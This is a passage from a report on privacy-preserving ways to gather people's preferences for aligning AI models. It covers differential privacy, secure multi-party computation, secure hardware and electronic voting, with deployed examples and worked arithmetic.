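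Google also trains its keyboard models, which predict the next word, on data that stay on people's phones, with a central ε between 0.69 and 10.61 depending on the language. This is probably the closest deployed counterpart to private fine-tuning, since private text from real users changes how a language model behaves. Collective alignment differs in that it is supposed to teach a model what people think it should say, rather than what they are likely to type.

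### Choosing the nearest text

Apple's 2025 method for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, comes closer to what delegates would do. Apple says it does not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions, but it wants to know what real emails look like so it can write realistic artificial ones.

MacRumors' *Here's How Apple Is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* explains that Apple generates many artificial emails on common subjects, such as an invitation to play tennis. It turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the email's language, topic and length, and sends these embeddings to a small number of iPhones. Each phone compares them with its owner's emails and sends Apple a noisy report of which artificial email is closest. Apple can then see which artificial emails most resemble real ones without receiving the real ones.

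A delegate could choose among candidate statements in the same way. The organiser would send out a list, the delegate would compare each statement with its memory of the nurse, and only a noisy choice would leave her phone. The list would provide the fixed set of possible answers that free text lacks. A long list would still require heavy noise. Even at ε = 4, a delegate using randomised response to choose among 100 statements would report its true choice only about 36% of the time.

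"Closest" means something different for a delegate than it does in Apple's method. Apple's phones look for text that resembles their owners' text, but people don't always agree with text that resembles their own. "The assistant should give its moral view of assisted dying" and "The assistant should not give its moral view of assisted dying" have almost the same language, topic and length, so the nurse's emails might closely resemble both. A delegate has to judge which one she would endorse, and Apple's method offers no evidence that software can do this.

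The list of candidates also matters more in a vote than in Apple's system. If Apple leaves out a common kind of email, its artificial data will be slightly less realistic, and it can add the missing kind later. But if the organiser of a vote leaves out the nurse's position, her delegate must pick a statement she doesn't hold, which is then counted as her view.

### Summarising conversations without publishing them

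AI companies face a similar problem when they study how people use their chatbots, because the conversations are free text. Anthropic introduced a system called Clio for this purpose in 2024. A language model summarises each conversation, and the system groups similar summaries. A model then describes each group, under instructions to leave out private details. Clio discards groups that are too small and uses a model to check the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify a person.

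Clio has no formal privacy guarantee. Its protection depends on the models following their instructions and on the minimum group size, and a determined attacker might find a private detail left in the output. Google researchers introduced Urania in 2025 to provide such a guarantee. Urania adds noise when it groups the conversations and again when it selects keywords for each group. The language model that writes the final summary receives only those keywords, so the guarantee also covers the summary, even if the model makes mistakes.

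Urania's approach could give collective deliberation a private summary of people's reasons, which ordinary randomised response cannot, though the summary would lose detail. Keywords such as "hospice", "family" and "pressure" would show that many owners had raised the subject, but could lose the nurse's point that some patients feel they are a burden. Reasons that only a few people gave would tend to disappear under either system.

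Both systems also start with conversations that the company already holds. They protect people from readers of the summary, but the company remains a trusted curator. To keep the nurse's reasons from the developer as well, the analysis would have to run inside a protected environment or on reports that had already been randomised.

### From emoji to values

Because of the noise RAPPOR adds, Google could reliably detect a homepage among about 14 million participants only if at least roughly 14,000 of them used it. The analysis started with 8,616 candidate addresses and confirmed fewer than 0.5% of them, which together accounted for about 85% of the total. This was useful for spotting widespread malicious software, but in a vote on values, the missing 15% could include most of the minority views the process was meant to find.

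RAPPOR works less well with smaller groups. Erlingsson and colleagues tried it on 10,133 Windows computers, about as many as the delegates in this report's example. They collected about 18 program names from each computer, at an ε of about 1 per report, and identified only ten programs. One was a malicious program they were looking for, and the other nine were common Windows tasks they would expect to find on almost every machine.

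The companies could accept weak settings because the items they counted were mostly harmless. Access Now noted that none of Chrome's measurements contained what most people would consider very sensitive information. If the nurse's view on assisted dying were protected with the ε of 4 that Apple used for emoji, her manager could go from 50:50 to 98% sure of it. If the developer tightened the setting and put all related questions under one privacy budget that never refilled, her delegate's answers would again be nearly random, as in the twenty-question example.

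These deployments provide little evidence about manipulation, because few people have a reason to lie about their favourite emoji or set up fake phones to promote one. They also provide little evidence about fidelity, because a phone counts emoji its owner typed, and the only errors in its report come from the noise added for privacy. A delegate would report its own interpretation of an interview, and the aggregator's correction for noise would not fix any mistakes in that interpretation.

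## Deployed systems: secure multi-party computation

To protect people, local differential privacy adds so much noise that small groups disappear from the results. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) can keep the totals exact. It splits each report between two or more organisations, which would have to work together to read it.

### Splitting a score in two

Suppose three owners rate, from 0 to 10, a proposal that the assistant should not share its moral opinion of assisted dying. One owner, a nurse, gives it 8, and the other two give it 3 and 6. Two servers can use additive secret sharing to add these scores without having access to the individual scores. The arithmetic keeps only the last two digits of every number, so 108 counts as 8.

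The nurse's delegate picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 57, and sends it to server 1. The delegate sends server 2 the number that makes the two add up to 8 modulo 100, which is 51 because 57 + 51 = 108. The other two delegates do the same with their own random numbers.

| | True score | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 8 | 57 | 51 |
| Second owner | 3 | 24 | 79 |
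| Third owner | 6 | 90 | 16 |
| Total (last two digits) | 17 | 71 | 46 |

Each server publishes only its total. The totals, 71 and 46, add up to 117, so the owners' scores add up to 17, an average of about 5.7. The nurse's share of 51 reveals nothing to Server 2 about the nurse's score, because every score from 0 to 10 would have produced that share for exactly one choice of random number, and all the choices were equally likely.

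This assumes that the servers do not collude. If they do, they can add 57 to 51 and recover the nurse's score. The scores stay secret as long as one server is honest, but a correct total requires both to be honest, because either could announce a false sum.

### The sugar-beet auction

The first large practical use of MPC was an auction of Danish sugar-beet contracts. Several thousand farmers grew beets for Danisco, the country's only processor, and cuts in EU support had made it urgent to move production to the farms where it paid best. Each bid stated how much a farmer would buy or sell at every possible price, which revealed much about the farm's finances. Farmers were reluctant to show this to Danisco, which was renegotiating their contracts. But running the auction without Danisco was also unacceptable, because the company administered the contracts and some of them served as security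 for debts that farmers owed it.

*Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, 2009) describes a compromise in which Danisco, the growers' association and the researchers' project each ran one of three servers. No single operator could read a bid, though any two could have done so together. On 14 January 2008, three laptops computed the price for 1,229 bidders, and about 25,000 tons of production rights were traded.

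The bidding went smoothly, except that some farmers' computers took up to a minute to encrypt a bid of 4,000 numbers. The organisers did not guard against cheating bidders, because they thought hardly anyone would rewrite the bidding program. In a survey, about 80% of the farmers who responded said keeping their bids confidential was important.

In collective alignment, the AI developer would be in much the same position as Danisco, with a stake in the result and a reason to want the reports. The auction suggests that such a company can run one of the servers if a body representing the participants runs another.

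Bogetoft and colleagues also considered a simpler design, with one party removing the names from the bids and another decrypting them. They rejected it because even anonymous bids would have revealed to Danisco how much farmers were willing to trade at other prices. Anonymous rankings would likewise reveal to a developer much more than which answer won.

### Pay gaps in Boston

In 2014 the City of Boston asked for a way to collect companies' pay data without exposing it, according to Boston University's *From Data to Policy* (2025). At first no third party would risk holding the raw figures. *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes a solution that needs only a web browser. The browser adds a random number to each of an employer's pay totals and sends the masked figure to the university. It encrypts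 the random number so that only the Boston Women's Workforce Council can read it. The university adds up the masked figures, the Council adds up the random numbers, and subtracting the Council's sum from the university's gives the true total.

The 2016 study covered 69 companies and 112,600 employees, according to the Boston Women's Workforce Council. By 2017 there were 114 participating companies with 166,705 employees, about 16% of the area's workforce. *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* (Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) reports that white women earned 75 cents for every dollar a white man earned, and black women 52 cents. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports an overall gender pay gap of 12 cents in 2025, based on 125,000 employees at 101 organisations.

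The main practical difficulty was human error. One badly wrong entry can ruin a total, and nobody can inspect the entries to find it, so the researchers made the web page warn employers about suspicious figures and let them resubmit. In a related project on spending with minority-owned businesses, one of the nine companies had a figure above the system's limit of about 4.3 billion. The researchers raised the limit by recomputing everyone's shares under MPC, without reading them, but they learned in the process that one company's figure exceeded the old limit.

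Employers also had to trust the web page, which handled their figures before masking them and could have sent a copy to its maker. According to a later project on web-based MPC, existing systems split the computation between several parties but still rely on one party to distribute the software. The project addresses this with a browser extension that runs the code only if several auditors have approved it. A delegate would need a similar safeguard, because the software that splits the nurse's score must have access to the whole score.

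According to a legal analysis of MPC, most uses so far have involved data that privacy law does not protect, such as company figures, and using MPC does not automatically make a project lawful. Lawyers would still have to ask whether the shares count as personal data and who is liable if the operators collude. Those questions would be pressing for a system that handled people's religious and political views.

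### Secure sums on phones and browsers

Google uses secure aggregation when it trains models on data that stay on people's phones. *Deploying Cryptography in Practice*, a lecture by the Google cryptographer Seth, gives this as an example of deployed MPC. In the version Google researchers published in 2017, each pair of phones agrees on a random number. One phone adds the number to its model changes and the other subtracts it, so the random numbers cancel when the server computes the sum.

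If a phone loses its connection halfway through, its random numbers no longer cancel. The phones therefore split the secrets needed to remove those numbers among themselves in advance, and if enough phones stay connected, they can help the server remove them. With about 1,000 phones each sending a million numbers, the method used 1.73 times as much data as sending the changes openly.

Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh invented at Stanford in 2017, splits data between servers, as in the worked example, and adds a check for invalid inputs. Mozilla began testing it in a pre-release version of Firefox in 2018. In July 2024 Mozilla included a Prio-based experiment in Firefox 128, switched on by default, to count how often people acted on advertisements. The privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint in Austria that September, mainly about the lack of consent, which cryptography cannot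 provide. Owners may also object if their delegates vote without asking them.

Prio was also used in the COVID-19 response. Apple and Google's Exposure Notifications system warned people whose phones had been near the phone of someone who later tested positive. Health authorities wanted to know how well the system worked, but its designers had deliberately prevented anyone, including the two companies, from learning who received a warning. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a non-profit, joined Apple, Google, the research organisation MITRE and the US National Cancer Institute to collect statistics on its performance (Geoghegan, 2022, *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*).

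Phones using Exposure Notifications sent encrypted shares to one server at ISRG and another at the National Institutes of Health. The shares passed through Apple's and Google's servers, which could not read them. MITRE's server then passed the combined results to the health authorities (MITRE, 2023). The phones also added noise with a local ε of 8, which is weak protection for a single report. Desfontaines notes that Apple and Google's paper did not state the privacy unit, the number of totals or the minimum number of participants, so the overall guarantee is unclear. Apple and Google shut down Exposure Notifications in September 2023.

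The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, is developing a common protocol for such systems. According to Divvi Up's *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol*, engineers from Divvi Up, Cloudflare and Mozilla began the work in February 2021. Divvi Up is a service that ISRG created to run private measurements.

The protocol is not yet a finished standard. Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026) published version 20 of the draft, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, in October 2026. The working group has agreed on the text in principle, but the draft still needs revisions and a formal write-up, and the group is almost three years past its December 2023 target.

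Large companies continue to build on the protocol. *In-Band Task Provisioning for DAP* (Wang and Patton, 2026), by engineers at Apple and Cloudflare, proposes an extension for setting up new measurements, and Thomson (2026), of Mozilla, proposes one for measuring advertising. These drafts are evidence of interest, but they do not establish how many services run the protocol today or how many people those services cover.

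### Malformed votes and insincere ones

Suppose the nurse's delegate votes for C among answers A to D by sending the numbers (0, 0, 1, 0), with each number split into shares. A cheat could send (0, 0, 500, 0) and count as 500 people. Neither server could detect this, because a share of 500 looks as random as a share of 1.

Prio's solution is to make the delegate prove that its vote is valid. Every entry $x$ must satisfy

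$$x(x-1)=0$$

which only 0 and 1 do, and the four entries must add up to 1. The servers can check the sum by adding their shares, but they cannot easily multiply numbers that neither of them knows. The delegate does know the numbers, so it works out the multiplications and sends the results as additional shares. The servers then test these results together with random values that the delegate could not predict. A valid vote always passes, while an invalid one, such as 500, has a negligible chance of passing. The servers learn only whether the vote is valid.

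A vote for C passes the checks whether the owner prefers C, is lying to block A, or has a delegate that misunderstood the interview. Geoghegan and colleagues distinguish "validity" from "correctness" and check only validity. The checks still limit the damage from a false vote, because it counts only once.

Fake participants can also submit valid votes. Under the draft standard, organisers may require a credential with each report, but they don't have to. The standard also suggests sending reports through an intermediary that removes network addresses, which could otherwise show a server who took part. In that arrangement, the intermediary would check the credentials.

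These systems were not designed to resist coercion. Geoghegan and colleagues note that the protocol does not prevent participants from deliberately revealing their own data. The nurse's manager could demand to see both shares, or the random number that her delegate used to create them. The protocol also gives the nurse no proof that the servers counted her vote. Providing such proof is a central aim of encrypted vote counting.

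### What a total can reveal

MPC hides the inputs to a computation but doesn't make the result safe to publish. In the three-owner example, the second and third owners can subtract their own scores from 17 and learn that the nurse gave 8. With 10,000 owners, a dishonest organiser could submit 9,999 fake reports and subtract them from the total to learn the one real score. A server that chooses which reports to add together could also fill a batch with one person's reports.

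The draft standard has several rules to reduce these risks. The servers may count each report only once, and they must not release a total until they have a minimum number of reports, which the organisers agree on. They also may not add late reports to a released total and publish it again, since the difference between the two totals would expose the late reports. The early Boston studies required at least five contributors, which would offer little protection if four of the five shared their data with each other.

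A minimum group size also doesn't protect against fake participants or comparisons between overlapping groups, so organisers often combine MPC with differential privacy. Each server can add its own noise to its total. A dishonest server knows its own noise, but the other server's noise still protects the result. At ε = 1, the combined noise would typically shift a yes-or-no count by about 2 votes, slightly more than a single trusted curator's noise would.

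Massachusetts has used this combination for statewide workforce statistics. The *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026) draws on 1,526 forms from private employers, covering about 760,000 employees. With a total ε of 1.1875, each published count had a 95% chance of being within 45 people of the value computed from the forms. An error of that size is very small for large groups but makes the count useless for a group of 30. The methodology appendix does not specify the privacy unit, so it is unclear whether the privacy guarantee covers one employee's data or a whole company's.

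MPC protected these data only from the analysis stage onwards. The employers had filed ordinary PDF forms, some handwritten, so the researchers first had to extract the numbers with text-recognition software and correct large errors by hand. They ran the software on computers that had never been connected to the internet, but they still had access to the raw forms, much as a delegate's host could have access to the owner's interview.

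### What preferences could go through MPC today

The draft standard supports counts, sums, lists of sums and tallies of which option people chose. These cover yes-or-no votes, average ratings and short rankings. Four answers can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a delegate can choose one of the 24, and anyone could work out the winner under the Borda count or instant-runoff voting from the totals. Ten answers can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, far more than the number of owners in the example. Most totals would be 0 or 1, and an unusual ranking could identify the person who submitted it.

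Standard reward-model training needs less information than this. Let $n_{CA}$ be the number of owners who prefer C to A. If everyone compares the same public answers, fitting the Bradley–Terry model means choosing the scores $r$ that maximise

$$\sum_{C\neq A} n_{CA}\,\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_C-r_A)}}$$

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of answers. The formula contains only totals. A developer could collect these totals through MPC, with some noise, and then train the reward model in the ordinary way without ever holding an individual's ranking.

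Methods that treat people as individuals are harder to run with secure multi-party computation. The approximately strategy-proof method of Kleine Buening and colleagues fits a model to each person's comparisons and takes medians, and the whole-person private training method of Zhang and colleagues measures how far participants differ from one another. Both require the servers to compare hidden numbers. Servers can add shares without exchanging messages, but Bogetoft and colleagues needed nearly ten rounds of communication to compare two hidden numbers, even after improving on a method that took more than a hundred.

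The servers' workload also depends on how many comparisons a rule requires. The sugar-beet auction needed only about 12 comparisons to search 4,000 prices, however many farmers took part. In an ordinary auction, where the servers must find the highest bid, the number of comparisons grows with the number of bidders. Instant-runoff voting has a similar problem if the organisers want to reveal only the winner, because in each round the servers must find the option with the fewest votes and transfer those votes without learning which option they eliminated.

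Training an entire model on shares takes far more computation. In 2022 Marcel Keller and Ke Sun trained a small network entirely under MPC to recognise handwritten digits. It reached 99.2% accuracy after 3.5 hours, while a similar network normally trains in minutes on an ordinary computer. Aitia, a two-party system for finding causal relationships in data, reduces the work of training its regression model from roughly the cube of the number of records to the square, so doubling the data takes about four times as much work instead of eight. Language models are much larger than either of these models, so federated learning trains on people's devices and uses MPC only to add up the changes.

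### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area with encrypted memory, which should prevent even the machine's operator from reading the data. Before sending anything, a phone can request a signed statement from the chip identifying exactly which program is running, a process called attestation. Such hardware can run complicated programs, including language models that read and summarise text, much faster than MPC can, so it suits deliberation better than secret sharing does.

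Google introduced a system of this kind, confidential federated analytics, in 2025 to find new words for its Gboard keyboard. Phones encrypt their words so that only a program with published code can decrypt them, and the program releases only differentially private results. Because the program adds noise to the totals, phones no longer have to add their own. Google reported that the system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

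Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone encrypts a request only for servers whose software appears in a public log, and Apple says the servers delete the data after answering. The system serves individuals and does not combine their data, so within the proposal it most resembles a place to run the delegate itself. A delegate has to read its owner's memory in plain language, and doing that with a large model under secret sharing takes a lot of computation.

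People who use secure hardware have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the published program and whoever controls the building. Bogetoft and colleagues objected in 2009 that a secure device still holds everyone's data in readable form, and somebody must install, update and back up the device like any other server. With MPC, no single machine holds the readable data.

Researchers have also broken the protection on several generations of these chips. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects such as timing or patterns of memory use. Others require physical access. In 2025, several teams defeated protections on recent Intel and AMD server processors by connecting inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory. The manufacturers generally treat physical attacks as outside what the chips are meant to prevent. This is a serious gap if the AI developer runs the data centre, because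 its staff would have physical access to the chips.

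## Electronic elections: secrecy, checking and coercion

For more than thirty years, election designers have worked on two problems that MPC leaves open. One is how to show the nurse that the count included her vote, and the other is how to stop her from proving to her manager how she voted. Both are harder to solve over the internet than at a polling station with paper ballots. The polling station handles them fairly well because observers can watch the box and the count, and voters can't show anyone their ballot once it is in the box.

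### From ballot to result

Suppose three owners vote yes (1) or no (0) on whether the assistant should withhold its moral opinion of assisted dying. Three trustees, perhaps the developer, a patients' group and a university, will decrypt the result. The arithmetic in this example uses only the remainder after division by 23, so 25 counts as 2.

The trustees pick the secret numbers 3, 4 and 2. They publish $2^3$, $2^4$ and $2^2$, and anyone can multiply these to get the public key, $h=2^9=512$, which leaves a remainder of 6. The exponent 9 is the full decryption key, and no single trustee knows it. With $g=2$, a delegate encrypts the vote $v$ by picking a random number $r$ and computing the pair

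$$(g^r,\; g^v h^r)$$

| | Vote | Random number | Encrypted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1 | 3 | (8, 18) |
| Second owner | 0 | 5 | (9, 2) |
| Third owner | 1 | 7 | (13, 6) |
| Combined | 2 | 15 | (16, 9) |

This is a version of ElGamal encryption, which many internet voting systems use. The election then has four steps:

1. Each delegate posts its encrypted vote on a public bulletin board. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2013), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, define this as a memory that everyone can add to and nobody can overwrite or erase.
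2. With each vote, the delegate posts a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden number is 0 or 1, so nobody can encrypt 500.
3. Anyone multiplies the first numbers of all the pairs together, and then the second numbers. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the result, (16, 9), is an encryption of the total.
4. Each trustee raises 16 to the power of their secret number and publishes the answer (2, 9 and 3), with a proof that they used the right secret. The three answers multiply to 8. Dividing 9 by 8 in this arithmetic gives 4, which is $2^2$, so there were two yes votes.

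Nobody has decrypted any individual ballot, though the three trustees could if they all colluded. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody could do the equivalent of working back from 6 to 9 on an ordinary computer.

Adding up encrypted ballots works for votes and short lists of options. For long rankings, election systems usually mix the ballots instead. A server multiplies each pair by a fresh encryption of 0, which turns the nurse's (8, 18) into, say, (9, 4) without changing her vote. It then shuffles the list and publishes a proof that it did not change or drop any votes. After several servers do this, the trustees decrypt the individual ballots, and nobody can link them to voters as long as at least one server keeps its shuffle secret.

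A voting system is end-to-end verifiable if voters can check that it encrypted their choice correctly and recorded the ballot, and anyone can check that the total follows from the recorded ballots. The public board and the proofs make the last two checks possible. Checking the encryption is harder, since a hacked device could show "yes" and encrypt "no". Helios, an open-source voting system, lets voters challenge the device after it has encrypted a vote. The device must then reveal its random number so the voter can check the encryption on another machine, and it encrypts the vote again before casting it. If people challenged one ballot in ten at random, a program that altered 50 ballots would have about a 0.5% chance of going undetected.

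### Why checking can create a receipt

The nurse's manager can learn how she voted from the same random number she uses to check her ballot. If she tells him that it was 3, he can encrypt a yes vote with it, get (8, 18), and find that pair beside her name on the board.

Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994), in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, pointed out that all earlier verifiable election protocols had this defect. It enabled vote buying and coercion, which a voting booth makes impractical. They found the same defect in general protocols for computing a public result from private inputs, which include MPC. Juels and colleagues report that later researchers showed one of the 1994 schemes was not receipt-free.

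Juels and colleagues describe receipt-freeness as a voter's inability to prove to an attacker that she voted in a particular way, even if she wants to. The last condition matters because a voter who sells her vote wants to prove how she voted. If she can't, she can take the money and vote as she likes, which makes buying votes a poor investment.

Evidence that convinces the nurse will normally convince her manager too. Cryptographers can avoid this by giving her evidence that she could have forged. For example, a server could re-encrypt her ballot before posting it, so that her random number no longer opens it, and send her a proof that the vote inside is unchanged. Anyone with the nurse's secret key could fake such a proof for any vote, so her manager can't tell whether it is real, but she knows she didn't fake it. This works only if the server keeps its own random number secret and the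 manager didn't watch the exchange.

### Orders that need no receipt

A coercer can do a lot without learning how anyone voted. Juels and colleagues list three attacks that receipt-freeness alone doesn't stop:

- In forced abstention, the manager tells the nurse not to vote and looks for her name on the list of people who did.
- In randomisation, he makes her submit a randomly composed ballot. Neither of them may know what it says, but across a group of people he expects to disagree with him, their votes cancel out.
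- In simulation, he demands her secret key and votes in her place.

They call an election scheme coercion-resistant if a coercer can't tell whether a voter has complied with any such demand, even when a minority of the talliers are corrupt. Their scheme relies on fake credentials. When the nurse registers, she receives a secret number as her credential, and the registrar publishes an encrypted copy of it on the voter roll. Every ballot contains an encrypted credential. The talliers mix the ballots, compare the credentials with the roll without decrypting either, and discard any ballot whose credential doesn't match. If the manager demands her credential, she gives him an invented number. He votes with it, the talliers silently discard his ballot, and she votes later with her real credential.

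The nurse needs a private moment to register and another to vote, an anonymous internet connection, and the courage to hand over a fake credential. The talliers' work grows with the square of the number of voters, so 10,000 owners would require about 100 million comparisons in each round of voting. Juels and colleagues considered the scheme practical only for small elections. Later researchers have made it faster and built prototypes, but Estonia and Switzerland, which have two of the best-known internet voting programmes, use other methods.

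The scheme also excludes write-in votes. If the full results are public, a coercer can order someone to write in a random string of letters and then look for it. Free-text reports would have the same weakness, since the manager could tell the nurse to have her delegate include an odd phrase. Long rankings can also identify a voter. With ten candidate answers, a coercer could dictate the first choice and still have 362,880 ways to order the rest, enough to give each of 10,000 owners a different one. Encrypted addition prevents this if only the totals become public.

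### Voting again in Estonia

Estonia has held legally binding internet votes since 2005. Online ballots grew from 9,287 that year to 312,182 in the 2023 parliamentary election, or 51.1% of all votes, according to Envisioning's *Internet voting in national elections*. In the October 2025 local elections, 270,818 of 594,117 voters voted online, about 46%, according to the official election site Valimised.ee. That share is close to the 46.9% that FES, a German political foundation, reports for 2021.

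The main defence against coercion is letting people vote again, which is simple enough for ordinary voters to do. They can vote online as often as they like over six days, and only the last online vote counts. A paper vote replaces any online one. A manager who watches the nurse vote on Tuesday doesn't know whether she voted again on Friday. The defence fails if he keeps the identity card she needs to vote online and stops her from going to the polling station.

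It also depends on him not seeing that a second ballot arrived. Estonia has auditors check the proofs of mixing and decryption instead of putting the encrypted ballots on a public board, so the public has to rely on fewer people than it would with the system in the three-owner example.

Voters can check their own ballot with a phone app for a short time after voting. Nearly 10% of online voters did so in the 2024 European election, according to *I-voting* (2025), published by RIA, Estonia's state information system authority. If the voters who check were a random sample, a program that altered 100 ballots would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of avoiding every check. But people with badly maintained computers may be the easiest to hack and the least likely to check.

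Researchers have been much more critical than election observers. A team including the computer scientist J. Alex Halderman watched the 2013 local elections and rebuilt the system in a laboratory. *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System* (2014) showed that malicious software on voters' computers or on the counting server could change votes, and recommended that Estonia stop voting online. Estonia later added mixing and proofs of correct decryption. Olivier Pereira then studied the phone check, which protects voters from hacked computers. His *Individual Verifiability and Revoting in the Estonian Internet Voting System* showed that a compromised voting program could still defeat the check by exploiting the option to vote again, which protects voters from coercion. A ballot can pass the check and still not count if a later one replaces it.

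The Council of Europe's *Local Elections in Estonia* (2025) called the October elections, including the internet voting, well organised and transparent. Its 16 observers could judge procedures but were unlikely to notice ballots altered on home computers. Baltic News' *Estonia’s mobile voting delayed by auditing concerns* (2025) reports that the national electoral committee narrowly voted against introducing voting by phone that autumn because of concerns about how to audit it. A delegate that ran on its owner's phone would raise the same auditing concerns.

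### Switzerland's public review

Swiss voters get a sheet by post with a separate code for each possible answer. After they vote, the website displays the codes for the answers it received. A hacked computer that changed an answer wouldn't have the code for the voter's original choice. However, voters can't escape a coercer by voting again online, and anyone who holds the sheet while watching them vote can read the codes too.

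In early 2019 Swiss Post opened its code to outside researchers. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Vanessa Teague and Pereira soon found a flaw in the proof that each mixing server publishes. The proof relied on commitments, numbers of the form $g^m h^r$, where $r$ is random, that are supposed to fix a hidden value $m$. They do so only if nobody knows which power of $g$ gives $h$. In the three-owner example, 18 commits the nurse to a vote of 1 with the random number 3. Someone who knows that 6 is $2^9$ can calculate that a vote of 0 with the random number 8 also gives 18. The Swiss system had no check to stop a server's operator from knowing the corresponding power. An operator who knew it could have replaced votes and still produced a proof that passed.

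The Federal Chancellery started a review of online voting that March, and cantons stopped offering it later in the year. Trials resumed in 2023 with a revised system that has what the Federal Chancellery calls "complete verifiability". Swiss Post now invites hackers to attack the system every year. According to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026), they submitted 85 reports in July 2026, of which the company confirmed six. None was critical. The most serious could have made the voting server unavailable, but couldn't have affected votes already cast. In 2025 Swiss Post confirmed only one finding, which didn't affect security, but about half as many internet addresses connected to the test system that year.

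The 2019 flaw is a good argument for publishing the code of any system that counts delegates' reports. The checking software cannot distinguish a false proof from a true one when such a flaw exists, so somebody has to notice that the underlying mathematics allows false proofs to pass.

Five Swiss cantons offered online voting on 29 November 2026, according to Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026). Neuchâtel offered it for the first time since 2019, and 9,755 of the 19,115 people registered to vote online did so. Graubünden received 18.4% of its votes online. All five cantons plan to expand online voting.

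### Ballots that nobody could count

In the federal votes of 8 March 2026, the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt couldn't decrypt 2,048 online ballots, about 3.4% of those cast. Officials tried to open the electronic ballot box with three USB sticks, but none of them worked, even with the correct code, according to a cantonal spokesman. Experts from Swiss Post and the Basel police couldn't recover the data. About 10,300 Swiss citizens abroad and 30 voters with disabilities were entitled to vote online (Swissinfo, 2026).

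The missing votes didn't change the national results. The cantonal government accepted one voter's complaint that the failure had violated her political rights, and prosecutors began criminal proceedings. Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026) raises the possibility of sabotage, as well as questions about what the sticks contained and why all three failed. The Federal Chancellery had commissioned a security company, Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, to examine whether the cantons met federal requirements. The examination covered Basel-Stadt in January 2026, two months before the failure.

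The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had made a similar mistake a few months earlier, when it used Helios to elect seven directors and officers in October and November 2025. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decryption required all three parts. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part, even though he had helped design elections run by several authorities in the 1990s. The association had to void the election. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that it held a new vote from 21 November to 20 December, with a new trustee and a rule that any two of the three parts would be enough to decrypt the result.

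The new rule makes a lost key less serious and collusion easier. heise online's *WTF* notes that the association originally considered two colluding trustees a greater danger than locking itself out. The table compares three arrangements, assuming for illustration that each trustee independently has a 1% chance of losing their key.

| Parts needed | Trustees who must collude to read a ballot | Chance that nobody can count the votes |
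|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 3% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.001% |

Adding trustees improves secrecy and reliability, but the organiser has to find five independent people or bodies. If the AI developer appointed all five, the table would be a poor guide to the real risk of collusion. The table also assumes that trustees lose their keys independently, whereas in Basel all three USB sticks failed at once.

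Unprecedented demand overwhelmed New South Wales's iVote system during local elections on 4 December 2021. Sneddon's *Singleton Council election declared a void* reports that 55 people in Singleton were unable to vote, and iTnews' *Court orders re-vote in three NSW councils after iVote glitch* reports that the missing votes exceeded the margin. The Supreme Court voided the results in three council areas at the electoral commissioner's request, and the state dropped iVote indefinitely.

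A developer could repeat a vote on its model's behaviour more easily than a council can repeat an election. These failures were also obvious, which is an advantage over undetected fraud. The IACR's election page, for instance, showed which trustee's part was missing. Still, none of the verification methods could recover the lost votes.

### Automated vote buying

Juels and colleagues mention an early website that auctioned votes, where buyers had to trust the sellers. Blockchains have since made that trust unnecessary in some votes. Many blockchain projects are run by decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote with tokens, usually in public. A program on the blockchain can hold a buyer's money and release it automatically to anyone who votes as instructed. In some projects, websites openly pay token holders for their votes.

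Secret ballots would not necessarily stop vote buying. In *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018), Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Juels described a hidden version that uses secure hardware. The seller gives the hardware control of a voting key, and the hardware guarantees that the key is used to vote as the buyer wants. Buyer and seller needn't know each other, and outsiders may be unable to tell how many votes have been bought. The scheme is a form of the simulation attack in which the voter cooperates, so removing receipts doesn't prevent it. A group that included Juels later built a prototype.

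One defence is MACI, software that grew out of a proposal by Buterin. Voters can secretly replace their voting key, so a buyer can't be sure the key he paid for still works. But the usual version relies on a coordinator who can read the votes and must not collude with buyers.

Selling control of a delegate could be even easier than selling a key, though this is an inference, since the research on DAOs mostly concerns human token holders. The owner could accept a payment, change one setting and leave the delegate to vote for the buyer on hundreds of questions. Each vote on how a chatbot should answer may be worth very little, but the buyer could buy them in bulk.

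### How long the votes stay secret

A public board lets anyone check the count, but also lets anyone keep a copy of the encrypted ballots. If somebody breaks the encryption in 2046, they can read every vote posted in 2026. The nurse may still be working then and hold the same views on assisted dying, so the disclosure could still harm her.

ElGamal encryption is safe only as long as nobody can compute the secret exponent from the public key, which a large enough quantum computer could do. Organisations are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, much of which depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

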